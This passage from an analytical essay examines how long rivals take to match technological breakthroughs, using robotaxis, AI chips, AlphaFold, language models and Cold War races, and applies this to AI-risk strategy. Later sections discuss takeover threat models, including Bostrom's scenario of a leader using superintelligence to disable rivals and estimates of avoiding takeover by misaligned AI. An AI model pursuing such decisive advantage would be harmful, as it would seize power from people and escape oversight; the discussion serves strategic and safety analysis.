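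Collins concluded that much of the skill was tacit. If so, followers who hire or visit the leader's people should do better than those who only read the leader's papers. In an interview published by Fetz and Collins, he later called his finding a very clean result, because everyone with a working laser had spent time with others who had one. But the sample was small, and contact wasn't always necessary. A British government laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. In a more extreme case, Western physicists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

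AI researchers have often managed without this kind of contact. RoseTTAFold's developers had little more than the outline from DeepMind's talk. The OpenFold team could check its work against DeepMind's program, which laser builders couldn't do with a journal article. Working code seems to replace much of what Collins's physicists learned from visits, although the OpenFold team couldn't learn from it how DeepMind had trained the network.

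### Many choices that depend on one another

Rivkin's *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000) explains why rivals may fail to copy a strategy even when they know exactly what the leader does. It models a strategy as a set of choices that affect one another, and leaves out all the usual barriers to imitation, such as scarce resources. With 50 choices and two options for each, there are 2^50, or about 1.1 quadrillion, combinations, far too many to try. A company that improves one choice at a time tends to get stuck at a "local peak", where any single change makes things worse even though a better combination exists. Copying the leader's whole strategy is also risky, because a small error can carry a large penalty.

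A much simpler calculation gives the flavour. Suppose a follower copies each of N choices correctly with probability 0.95, and every one must be right:

chance of success = 0.95^N

If a rival has a 95% chance of matching each choice independently, its chance of matching all of them is about 60% for 10 choices and about 8% for 50. Porter also reasoned from the probability that competitors can match each of a company's activities in *What is strategy*.

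The result assumes that the follower gets only one attempt. If it can test each choice separately and retry the wrong ones once, the chance of getting a given choice right rises to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the chance of getting all 50 right rises to 88%. If it can test only the finished system and has to start afresh each time, it will need 13 attempts on average. That takes half a year at two weeks per attempt, but 26 years at two years per attempt, which is roughly how long a new chip takes. Real engineers learn from each failure and would do better than this, but complexity is clearly a much bigger obstacle when tests are slow or don't reveal which part is wrong.

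The follower may not need to get everything right. With 50 choices, it makes 2.5 errors on average. If each error lowers performance by 2%, the average copy performs about 95% as well as the original, but if each error halves performance, the average falls to 28%. OpenFold was close to the first case, since it matched AlphaFold 2 overall despite a bug that affected most of its training. A driverless taxi is closer to the second, or worse, because one badly handled situation can stop the whole service.

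Copying part of a rival's strategy can also help a company by dislodging it from its old habits, after which it searches for a better combination of its own. Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010) found this effect in *How Much to Copy?*, which simulated companies that copied more or fewer of a successful rival's practices. They concluded that even a company able to copy everything should do so only occasionally. *Revisiting the imitation assumption* argues that imitation makes a company more likely to catch up with the leader, but also more likely to do far worse than if it had never imitated.

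The leader has to copy itself when it expands. *Reproducing knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) finds that better information helps the leader most when complexity is moderate. The simple formula gives the same pattern. If the leader repeats each choice correctly 99% of the time and a rival 95%, they do almost equally well with one choice. With 50 choices, the leader succeeds 61% of the time and the rival 8%. With 500, both nearly always fail. This may be one reason Waymo could add new cities while several rivals were still struggling to open in their first.

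### Learning that money cannot hurry

Companies can buy chips and cars, but they have to build up things like a reputation, staff who know the company's systems, and the ability to do good research. In *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, Dierickx and Cool (1989) compare know-how to the water in a bathtub. Research spending is the flow from the tap, and a leak is knowledge going out of date. A company can raise its research spending at any moment, but its know-how still takes time to grow.

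Doubling the rate of research spending doesn't usually double the rate of progress. Dierickx and Cool cite evidence that "crash" research programmes achieve less than programmes that spend the same money over a longer period. They illustrate this with a story in which a British lord attributes his perfect lawn to good soil, good seed, and five centuries of watering and mowing.

Gaining know-how faster can cost more in total, as a hypothetical example shows. If the know-how a company gains in a year equals the square root of its spending in millions of dollars, spending $100 million a year for four years yields 4 × 10 = 40 units. Spending the same total over two years yields only about 28. To reach 40 units in two years, the company would have to spend $400 million a year, or twice as much in total.

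The prediction is that rich followers will take nearly as long as the leader did, or pay far more to go faster. China's first stealth fighter fits well, since it took about as long to develop as the F-22 despite stolen designs. Intel also fits, because it bought two AI chip companies and still didn't get a successful chip. Tesla fits less well, because it went from supervised driving to a driverless service in about two years, while Waymo took five or six from a similar level.

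As techniques improve, some of the leader's knowledge loses its value and a latecomer never has to acquire it, which may explain Tesla's speed. *Entry-timing strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) reviews several studies in which rapid technological change made it hard for early entrants to keep their advantage. Followers can also find a substitute for what the leader has built. Xerox had a large service network for its photocopiers, so Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing. Google's rivals likewise bought Nvidia's chips instead of designing their own.

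### Complementary assets

The economist David Teece argued in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986) that inventors often lose to imitators because making money from an invention also takes complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and customer support. Generic assets, such as a factory that can make any running shoe, are easy to buy or rent. If the invention is easy to copy, whoever owns the specialised assets it needs has the advantage.

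Teece's revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, uses the example of the CAT scanner, which combines X-rays into a picture of a slice of the body. The British company EMI invented it and began selling it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't easily provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had the staff to provide both. General Electric was taking orders by 1976, EMI had lost its lead by 1978, and it soon left the business.

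Teece's theory predicts that followers who already own the specialised assets will catch up faster than those who have to build them. The driverless-taxi cases give it only limited support. Tesla's factories and charging network helped it add cars very quickly in late 2026, but they hadn't helped it remove the safety monitors sooner. General Motors and Ford could build plenty of cars, yet both gave up on driverless taxis. Their factories would have helped only once they had a system that drove well enough. Moreover, the theory was meant to explain who profits from an invention, not how soon a rival can make one.

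### Delays in parallel and in sequence

Most followers face several of these obstacles at once, and the total delay depends on whether they can work on them at the same time. If a follower gathers its inputs in parallel, it waits for the slowest. If each step has to wait for the one before, the delays add up:

parallel: lag = the longest of t₁, t₂, …, tₙ

in sequence: lag = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

An obstacle can be real and expensive without adding to a follower's lag. Suppose a follower needs 6 months to collect data, 9 to hire engineers, 12 to get chips and 18 to get a permit. These steps take 18 months in parallel or 45 in sequence. In the parallel case, getting the chips sooner wouldn't shorten the lag, because the follower would still be waiting for its permit.

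Even when rivals gather the inputs they need in parallel, needing more of them tends to lengthen the wait, because one is likely to be late. If five inputs are each equally likely to take 6 or 12 months, each takes 9 months on average. But the chance that all five arrive in 6 months is 1 in 32, so the average wait for the whole set is 11.8 months.

A rich laboratory can buy chips, collect text and hire engineers at the same time, then train a language model in a few months. Developing a chip takes longer because designers must wait for a factory to make it before they can test it in a data centre. Google needed two or three years for each generation of its chips, and a company that abandons a design has to repeat much of the work.

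Driverless taxis were slowed most by sequential work, because engineers have to deal with so many rare situations one after another. A bigger fleet finds problems faster, but some problems still appear only after engineers have fixed earlier ones. Zoox was already carrying passengers for free while it waited for permission to charge fares, so its regulatory and engineering delays partly overlapped and can't simply be added together.

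### Comparing the cases

The table lists seven features that might have slowed followers in ten cases. "Shown" means direct evidence exists that the feature delayed at least one follower or made it give up. "Plausible" means the feature was present and could have mattered, but nobody has isolated its effect. "Absent" means the feature was missing, or nothing in the case suggests it slowed anyone. The lags in brackets are in months.

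| Case | Compute | Proprietary data | Special hardware | Integration and operations | Undisclosed method | Regulation | Weak motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's public service, American followers (16–63) | absent | plausible | plausible | shown | plausible | shown | shown |
| Waymo's public service, Baidu (22) | absent | plausible | absent | plausible | plausible | plausible | absent |
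| Google's TPU (43–95) | absent | absent | shown | shown | plausible | absent | shown |
| AlphaFold 2 (7 to come close, 21–24 to match) | plausible | absent | absent | absent | shown | absent | plausible |
| AlphaFold 3 on antibodies (26 or less) | plausible | absent | absent | absent | plausible | absent | absent |
| AlphaGo Zero (7) | shown | absent | absent | absent | plausible | absent | absent |
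| AlphaStar, all three races (over 85) | plausible | absent | absent | absent | plausible | absent | plausible |
| GPT-3 (7–23) | shown | absent | absent | absent | plausible | absent | shown |
| OpenAI's o1 (4) | absent | absent | absent | absent | plausible | absent | absent |
| F-22, first Chinese stealth fighter (144) | absent | absent | shown | plausible | plausible | plausible | absent |

These marks are judgements, and a specialist could reasonably change some of them. DeepMind withheld AlphaFold's training alignments and predicted structures. The AlphaFold rows count these as part of the undisclosed method, because outsiders could recreate them from public sources. AlphaChip isn't in the table because experts still disagree about whether it did anything that rivals needed to match.

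### Testing each feature

Language models are the clearest evidence that a need for compute doesn't by itself cause long delays. They need enormous amounts of it, yet rivals usually match them within two to seven months. Compute mostly determines who can follow. A shortage of it kept EleutherAI from training a model as big as GPT-3 and forced Leela Zero's developers to recruit volunteers, but DeepMind and Facebook could use their own machines. Export controls can leave a whole country short by stopping its companies from buying chips, which may be why Chinese laboratories find it hard to close the last few months of their gap.

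Proprietary data is the only feature not marked as shown anywhere in the table. Baidu opened a driverless service 22 months after Waymo without Waymo's data, and Tesla was slow despite having far more cars on the road than anyone else. Outsiders took about two years to fully match AlphaFold 2, even though the experimental structures it was trained on were public. It is still unclear whether Isomorphic's IsoDDE depends on private data. If Waymo is right that supervised driving produces the wrong kind of data, a follower can collect the right kind only by running a driverless fleet, so the effect of this data is hard to separate from the effect of operations.

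Secrecy about the method is at least plausible in every row, so it can't explain why some lags are 15 times as long as others. Publishing the method also didn't let rivals catch up immediately. Google described the first TPU in detail in April 2017, and Amazon's first AI chip entered service 32 months later. AlphaFold 3's developers published a full paper on the first day, but in early 2026 the open rebuilds still trailed it on antibodies.

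Missing details seem to matter most when a follower wants to match the original exactly. RoseTTAFold came close to AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind released the paper or the code, whereas OpenFold took 16 months after their release to equal it. A rough version needs the main ideas, which spread quickly, but the last few points of accuracy depend on many small choices about data filtering, training and error limits. A team may need a long training run to check just one of those choices. Rivkin's theory applies best to software in this situation.

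Special hardware slows followers mainly when nobody will sell it to them. Language models need specialised chips, which Nvidia sells. Waymo's rivals could buy lidar, and Baidu got it cheaply, but no company would sell China an engine as good as the F-22's. Google's rivals couldn't buy a TPU at first, but they could buy a good alternative.

Integrating the parts into a reliable system was often harder than building any one of them. Graphcore, for example, nearly matched TPU v4's peak speed but not its speed in actual training. For driverless taxis, the best evidence is Tesla, which had the cars, the cameras and a state with permissive rules but still had to wait for its software to be ready.

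Regulation delayed Zoox and stopped Cruise, but Tesla's slow start in Texas suggests that lighter rules wouldn't have made every follower quick. California suspended Cruise after a serious crash, so that delay came partly from the rules and partly from how Cruise had designed and run its service.

### The case that nobody needed it

Rivals' weak motivation could explain many of the long lags, even if the breakthroughs were not hard to copy. OpenAI waited most of a decade before seriously trying to build a chip, the leading laboratories lost interest in StarCraft, and the makers of Ariane 6 and Vulcan doubted that reusable boosters would be economical. Even with GPT-3, Google followed more slowly than DeepMind mainly because it was less convinced that bigger models were worth building.

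On this view, the lag has two parts:

lag = time before a serious attempt + time the attempt takes

The lag before a rival matches a breakthrough includes any years before it started trying, so the lag can overstate how hard the breakthrough was to match. If a company waits eight years and then succeeds in two, the ten-year lag makes the technology look five times as difficult as it was. There is a strong case that late starts explain the lag for in-house chips, and they are probably the best explanation for AlphaStar.

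Lack of motivation is a poor explanation for rivals' slow progress on driverless taxis and stealth fighters. Apple, Uber, General Motors and Ford spent years and a great deal of money on driverless vehicles before they gave up, and China spent heavily on engines for combat aircraft. The chipmaker Graphcore also had serious trouble, even though it had no other business to fall back on and so had a strong reason to succeed.

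Difficulty also affects a company's motive to imitate. A company should try when the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. If the gain is $500 million and the cost is $100 million, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20%. If unclear causes or hidden problems reduce the chance to 10%, the company will stay out, and outsiders may conclude that it had no use for the product. Ford's decision to close Argo partly fits this pattern, because its doubts about profit were also doubts about how soon the cars would be ready.

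What changed just before the followers succeeded helps show whether they had lacked a motive or found the work difficult. For AI chips, the main change was demand, as companies began buying so many GPUs that designing their own chips made financial sense. Their delay was therefore mostly due to a lack of motive. Tesla's delay was mostly due to difficulty, since Waymo's ride numbers had made demand obvious for years and Tesla said its fleet was small because it needed better software.

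### Which features the cases can separate

The cases are enough to show that compute requirements, proprietary data and undisclosed methods do not explain the longest delays. Rivals have caught up quickly where compute was essential, and slowly where the data was public or the method was published. Each of the three can slow imitation, but none is enough on its own to stop capable rivals from matching a breakthrough for five years.

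Integration and special hardware are much harder to separate. In both rows where integration is marked as shown, special hardware is at least plausible and weak motive is also shown. This overlap is to be expected, because a product that needs its own hardware and years of testing costs a lot, which puts some companies off. For driverless taxis, regulation overlaps with these features too, because a machine that can kill people tends to be regulated. No statistical method could assign each feature its share of the delay, because seven features have 128 possible combinations and there are only ten cases, several of which share a leader.

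Graphcore and Tesla both had most of the hardware and were still behind, which suggests that integration matters more than hardware. Slow testing probably held them back. A chip designer may wait two years to learn that a design was wrong, and a robotaxi company may have to drive millions of miles to find a rare fault. By contrast, a language-model developer can test many ideas on small models in days or weeks. AlphaFold 3 is an exception. Its followers could test their models against public structures without building hardware, but they still took up to 26 months to match it on antibodies.

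## What slow cases do to estimates of follower lag

People who study the risks of advanced AI use follower lag to estimate how long a leading developer could slow down before a rival passed it, and how large a lead one developer could build. An AI developer with a five-year lead, as Waymo had over some of its rivals, could pause for a long time to make its system safe, but it might also gain dangerous power over everyone else. Two months probably wouldn't be long enough for either.

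How long the leader can slow down depends on the rival's speed as well as the lag. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its usual pace, while the rival moves at f times that pace. The rival draws level after:

time = L / (f − s)

If the lead is four months and the rival moves at the leader's usual pace (f = 1), the leader can stop for four months or work at half speed for eight. If the rival drops to half speed when the leader stops, perhaps because it relied on the leader's ideas, the leader can stop for eight months.

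Opponents of a slowdown usually assume that rivals would continue at full speed. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines an American government that sees it is losing control of AI, while analysts insist that China would keep going if the United States slowed down alone.

### Bostrom's technology races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead of others in developing superintelligence to dominate the world. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in almost every field. To see how large the gap between projects might be, he looks at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union for technologies with military or symbolic importance.

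| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
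| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of such projects. Followers often benefited from spying, published information and knowing that the thing could be done. But he doubted that the average lag could shrink to zero, because some projects will have better staff or better ideas. A rival that had chosen a worse approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely.

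The median gap is 20 months, but no race had a gap close to that. Three gaps were 4 months or less, and three were 36 or more. Some also depend on which event counts as a match. Bostrom counts 36 months from the first American fusion bomb test to the first true Soviet fusion bomb, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion reactions in August 1953, nine months after the American test. The one-month gap in human spaceflight is between Yuri Gagarin's orbit and Alan Shepard's short flight into space. The first American to orbit the Earth did so ten months after Gagarin.

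Follower lags in AI since 2014 have mostly fallen within Bostrom's range of a few months to a few years, though a range that wide would include most lags. He probably overestimated how long a rival would need to switch approach, at least for language models, since DeepSeek followed OpenAI into reasoning models in about four months.

### Aschenbrenner on American leads

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the difference between a two-year and a two-month American lead could decide whether the world survived the arrival of superintelligence. With two years, the United States could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were safe. With two months, the same delay would leave it four months behind if China kept up the usual pace.

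Aschenbrenner expected Western laboratories to stay well ahead by default, with better algorithms that might be worth ten or even a hundred times more computing power. But he thought China could catch up by stealing the algorithms and building more power plants and data centres than the United States. Some people objected that stolen algorithms would be little use without tacit knowledge. He replied that Chinese engineers already knew how to train large models and someone could explain the rest in an hour-long call. He also compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later.

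Chinese developers have narrowed the gap since Aschenbrenner described their position in 2024. Yi-Large, his example of a strong Chinese model, roughly equalled GPT-4 but came out more than a year later, whereas the best Chinese models of late 2026 were a few months behind. Efficient methods, published ideas and distillation seem to explain much of the progress, though outsiders can't rule out theft. China didn't outbuild the United States. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Aschenbrenner's view that tacit knowledge wouldn't stop Chinese laboratories has held up well.

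### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorted possible responses to dangerous AI partly by how much time each would provide. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years (Plan A), and determined action by the American government might provide one to three years (Plan B). A leading company acting alone would have only its own lead, which he put at two to nine months (Plan C).

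Greenblatt then helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan for a company acting alone, which Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen, assumes that rivals would overtake the leader within 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company would pause for most of this lead but keep some in reserve, because the AI systems that took over the research afterwards would need time to work safely.

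The measured lags between language models, usually two to seven months, fall inside both ranges. But a company's closest rival is often in its own country. Google last caught up with Anthropic in less than eight weeks, so an American company that paused alone might keep its lead no longer than that. If a law slowed every American developer, how far Chinese developers lag behind would matter more.

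Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, has estimated how long each plan would stretch out the most dangerous period, from AI that can automate coding to AI that could take over the world. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports his figures:

| Plan | Length of the period | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% |
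| Leader spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 40% |
| Domestic regulation as well | about 1.5 years | 45% |
| Agreement between the United States and China | about 6 years | 72% |

Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers. If they are right, spending the lead adds only about five weeks but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. Most of that benefit would then have to come from how the company used its time and computing power rather than the extra weeks.

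Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It argued that the lead could grow to 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. Like Epoch AI, it expects companies with more chips to discover better algorithms too.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese rivals. The lag showed no clear sign of growing in the following months, and in September ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. But Anthropic's forecast is about 2028 and depends on new policies, so it is too early to say it was wrong.

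### Leaving out the unmatched cases

Bostrom's table has no unmatched cases, although the space race includes an obvious one. The United States landed people on the Moon in July 1969, and no other country has done so in the 57 years since. Adding that case to the other six would raise the median gap from 20 months to 36.

Averaging only the lags that have ended underestimates the typical lag, because the longest lags are the most likely to be still running. Suppose followers matched five of seven breakthroughs after 4, 7, 12, 24 and 63 months, and the other two are still unmatched after 36 and 108 months. The median of the five matched cases is 12 months.

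The Kaplan–Meier method, named after the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, also uses the two unfinished cases. It estimates the share of breakthroughs that are still unmatched after t months:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which a match occurred

Here n is the number of cases still under observation just before that time, and d is the number that followers matched at that time. An unmatched case counts towards n for as long as the researcher has observed it, then drops out without counting as a match.

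| Months | Cases under observation (n) | What happened | Share still unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | match | 6/7 = 86% |
| 7 | 6 | match | 86% × 5/6 = 71% |
| 12 | 5 | match | 71% × 4/5 = 57% |
| 24 | 4 | match | 57% × 3/4 = 43% |
| 36 | 3 | observation ends | 43% |
| 63 | 2 | match | 43% × 1/2 = 21% |
| 108 | 1 | observation ends | 21% |

The share of cases still unmatched first falls below half at 24 months, so the estimated median lag is 24 months, twice the median for the matched cases alone. The method can't give an ordinary average because 21% of the cases remain unmatched at the end, and nobody knows how long those lags will last. If we count only the first 108 months of each lag, the average is already 43 months, compared with 22 for the five matched cases.

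Treating the two unfinished lags as if they had ended at 36 and 108 months would leave the median at 24 months in this example. But it would lower the estimated share still unmatched after 63 months from 21% to 14%, and put the share after 108 months at zero. The error is largest for the longest lags, which matter most to anyone worried about a runaway leader.

But seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. A rough 95% interval for the share still unmatched at 24 months runs from 6% to 80%. The method also assumes that cases that drop out would have been matched at about the same rate as those that remain. That is reasonable if a case is unfinished only because the breakthrough was recent, but not if rivals have given up. The Soviet Union abandoned its attempt to land people on the Moon, and the leading laboratories lost interest in StarCraft. Including such cases improves estimates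 of how long leaders stay ahead, but worsens estimates of how long a determined rival would need to catch up.

### Collecting cases because they were slow

The opposite mistake is to look for long lags and then treat them as typical. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, posted *How common is it for one entity to have a 3+ year technological lead on its nearest competitor?* on an online forum, asking for examples of technology companies or research projects with such a lead. Answers included Google's search engine and the personal computers that Xerox's research centre built in the 1970s.

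Those examples show that long leads can happen, but not how often, because nobody was asked for the short ones. Kokotajlo knew this and wrote that solid statistics would be best. He also said he wasn't very interested in niche technologies that nobody else wanted, but one reply pointed out that it is often hard to tell a project that is far ahead from one that is "off on a weird tangent", and gave NASA's Moon landings as an example.

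Suppose that followers need 60 months to match 10% of breakthroughs and 6 months to match the rest. The mean lag is:

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 6 = 11.4 months

The median is still 6 months. If writers are nine times as likely to describe a slow case as a quick one, because a long lead makes a better story, half of the published cases will be slow. The mean lag across all published cases will then be 33 months, almost three times the true mean.

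A list of current leads overrepresents slow cases even if nobody chooses them for their slowness, because they stay unmatched for longer. Suppose one breakthrough appears every month, and rivals take 60 months to match a tenth of them and 6 months to match the rest. On average, 6 slow cases (0.1 × 60) and 5.4 quick ones (0.9 × 6) will be unmatched at any time, so slow cases will make up 53% of current leads.

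The two mistakes, collecting famous slow cases and leaving out unmatched ones, don't reliably cancel out, because one bias may be stronger than the other. It is better to choose a group of breakthroughs before checking how quickly rivals matched them, such as every model that set a record on a given test, and to keep the unmatched ones in the calculation.

### Which number matters for which decision

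In the same example, a developer that wants to pause without losing its lead should plan around the quick cases. If it paused for 11 months because the mean lag is 11.4 months, a rival would pass it nine times out of ten. The median works better here, but only because the quick cases, which make up 90% of the total, all have the same lag. If lags varied more, half of all rivals would catch up before the median, and a cautious developer would need a lower figure, such as the lag that 90% of cases exceed.

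The mean matters to someone who cares about the total over many breakthroughs, such as an investor with shares in a hundred leaders. Those leaders would have a combined lead of 1,140 months, with just ten companies accounting for 600 of them. An investor who relied on the median would expect only 600 months in total.

A government worried that one developer could become too powerful should look at the longest lags. A 10% chance of a five-year lead may be unacceptable even if rivals usually catch up in six months. If each of ten breakthroughs independently has that chance, the chance of at least one such lead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

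All three should also change their estimates as time passes. In the example, a leader that nobody has matched after six months must have one of the slow cases, so its lead will last another 54 months. Real lags don't divide so neatly into two groups, but a lead that outlasts the period in which most rivals catch up still shows signs that it may continue.

The number of rivals matters too. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Suppose each rival has a 20% chance of matching a breakthrough within six months, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%, and with twelve it is 93%. But Chinese companies all face the same chip shortage, so their chances aren't independent, and having many of them helps less than in this example.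 Bostrom also thought that only a handful of serious competitors usually pursue any one technical goal.

### Would advanced AI be quick or slow to match?

Rivals usually match today's language models within months, which supports a short estimate of follower lag. A thief could even copy a finished model's weights, which isn't possible with a robotaxi fleet. The lag could then be close to zero if the thief had enough chips to run the model.

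In a guest essay for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to a chapter by Bostrom, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a broader argument about why new technologies usually spread. A small group with a technical advantage still does less research than the rest of the world, he wrote, and it usually gains more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else.

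That calculation depends heavily on the size of the team. A 10,000-fold increase on $1 billion is $10 trillion, but a developer with a $100 billion budget would need only a hundredfold increase to reach that total. A decisive lead therefore becomes less far-fetched as AI companies grow, though a hundredfold jump that no rival could copy would still be extraordinary.

In the same guide, Grace quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher for nine years and never saw a choice of architecture (a system's overall design) make a huge difference. He thought "getting lots of detail right" mattered much more. If he was right, a single secret idea is unlikely to give anyone a long lead, but a follower may still need a long time to get the details right, as OpenFold's developers did.

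The case for slow matching is that advanced AI will require more than a good model. A developer may also need enormous data centres, private customer data, and staff and software that can keep millions of AI agents working reliably. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States strengthened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If both countries had equally good models and devoted the same share of their chips to running them, the United States could run about 11 copies for every Chinese one, so China would get less work done even though its models matched American test scores.

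Secrecy could also slow rivals down. Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison for AI than bombs are, because they don't need new factories. His example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. British government cryptographers knew two of its most important methods in the early 1970s, but academics didn't discover them until 1976 and 1978. The British kept a lead of several years even though the methods could be worked out on paper. But outside researchers didn't know about the British work, so they weren't trying to match it.

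Rivals with enough chips would probably be quick to match an advanced model that its developer shows or sells to the public. A large workforce of AI agents, or a model connected to factories, laboratories and weapons, would be more like the slow cases, such as robotaxis and fighter aircraft. A leader could therefore lose its advantage in test scores within months but keep its economic or military advantage for years.

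### When AI does the research

AI systems increasingly help develop their successors. This could lengthen or shorten the follower lag, but either way it would make each month of lead more valuable. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when its AI triples the speed of its progress. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader will have made a year's progress at its old speed.

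If the follower then speeds up just as much, it will reach every later level four months after the leader. The lag in months hasn't changed, but the difference in ability has tripled. To lengthen the lag, the leader needs something the follower can't get. If a shortage of chips let the follower move at only 1.5 times the old speed, it would need eight months to make the progress the leader made in four, and the lag would double to eight months.

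Anthropic expects something like this, since better models would help companies with more computing power discover better algorithms. RAND, an American research institute, has modelled a broader version in which competing blocs gain from better AI, wider use of it, and reinvestment of the profits. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap becomes permanent and policy changes can no longer close it. The model shows ways a leader could pull away from its followers, but it can't show how likely that is without good evidence on how strongly each gain leads to the next.

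Bostrom gives an example of how a constant lag could become decisive. A project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of its own improvement, then only three more to reach superintelligence. A rival six months behind would reach the self-improvement stage in month 15, three months after the leader already had superintelligence. If the leader could use those three months to disable its rivals, a six-month lead would be enough.

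Followers could also use AI research assistants to find errors in their code, test possible versions of an undisclosed method, or fill in details that the leader left out of a paper. OpenAI, for example, says its own models helped it develop its first chip. If such tools are for sale, companies other than the leader can benefit from them.

Shared ideas would shorten the lag too. Suppose a leader is 40 useful ideas ahead of its rival, and both gain 10 new ideas a month, mostly from published research. The rival needs four months to reach the leader's current position. If AI triples the rate at which everyone publishes and learns, it needs only about six weeks. The result is the opposite of the one in the chip example because the speed-up reaches both companies at once.

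The outcome therefore depends a good deal on what leaders keep to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. If leaders often do this, they will have better research assistants than their followers, who will also have fewer outputs to train on. A follower that relies on the leader's released models would slow down if the leader stopped releasing them. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan covers an extreme case in which leaked models and algorithms drive most of China's progress. They argue that an early slowdown would then put the leader at almost no disadvantage, because China would slow down too.

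So far, the growing use of AI in research hasn't clearly changed the lags between public models, though those lags wouldn't reflect a lead in private research models.
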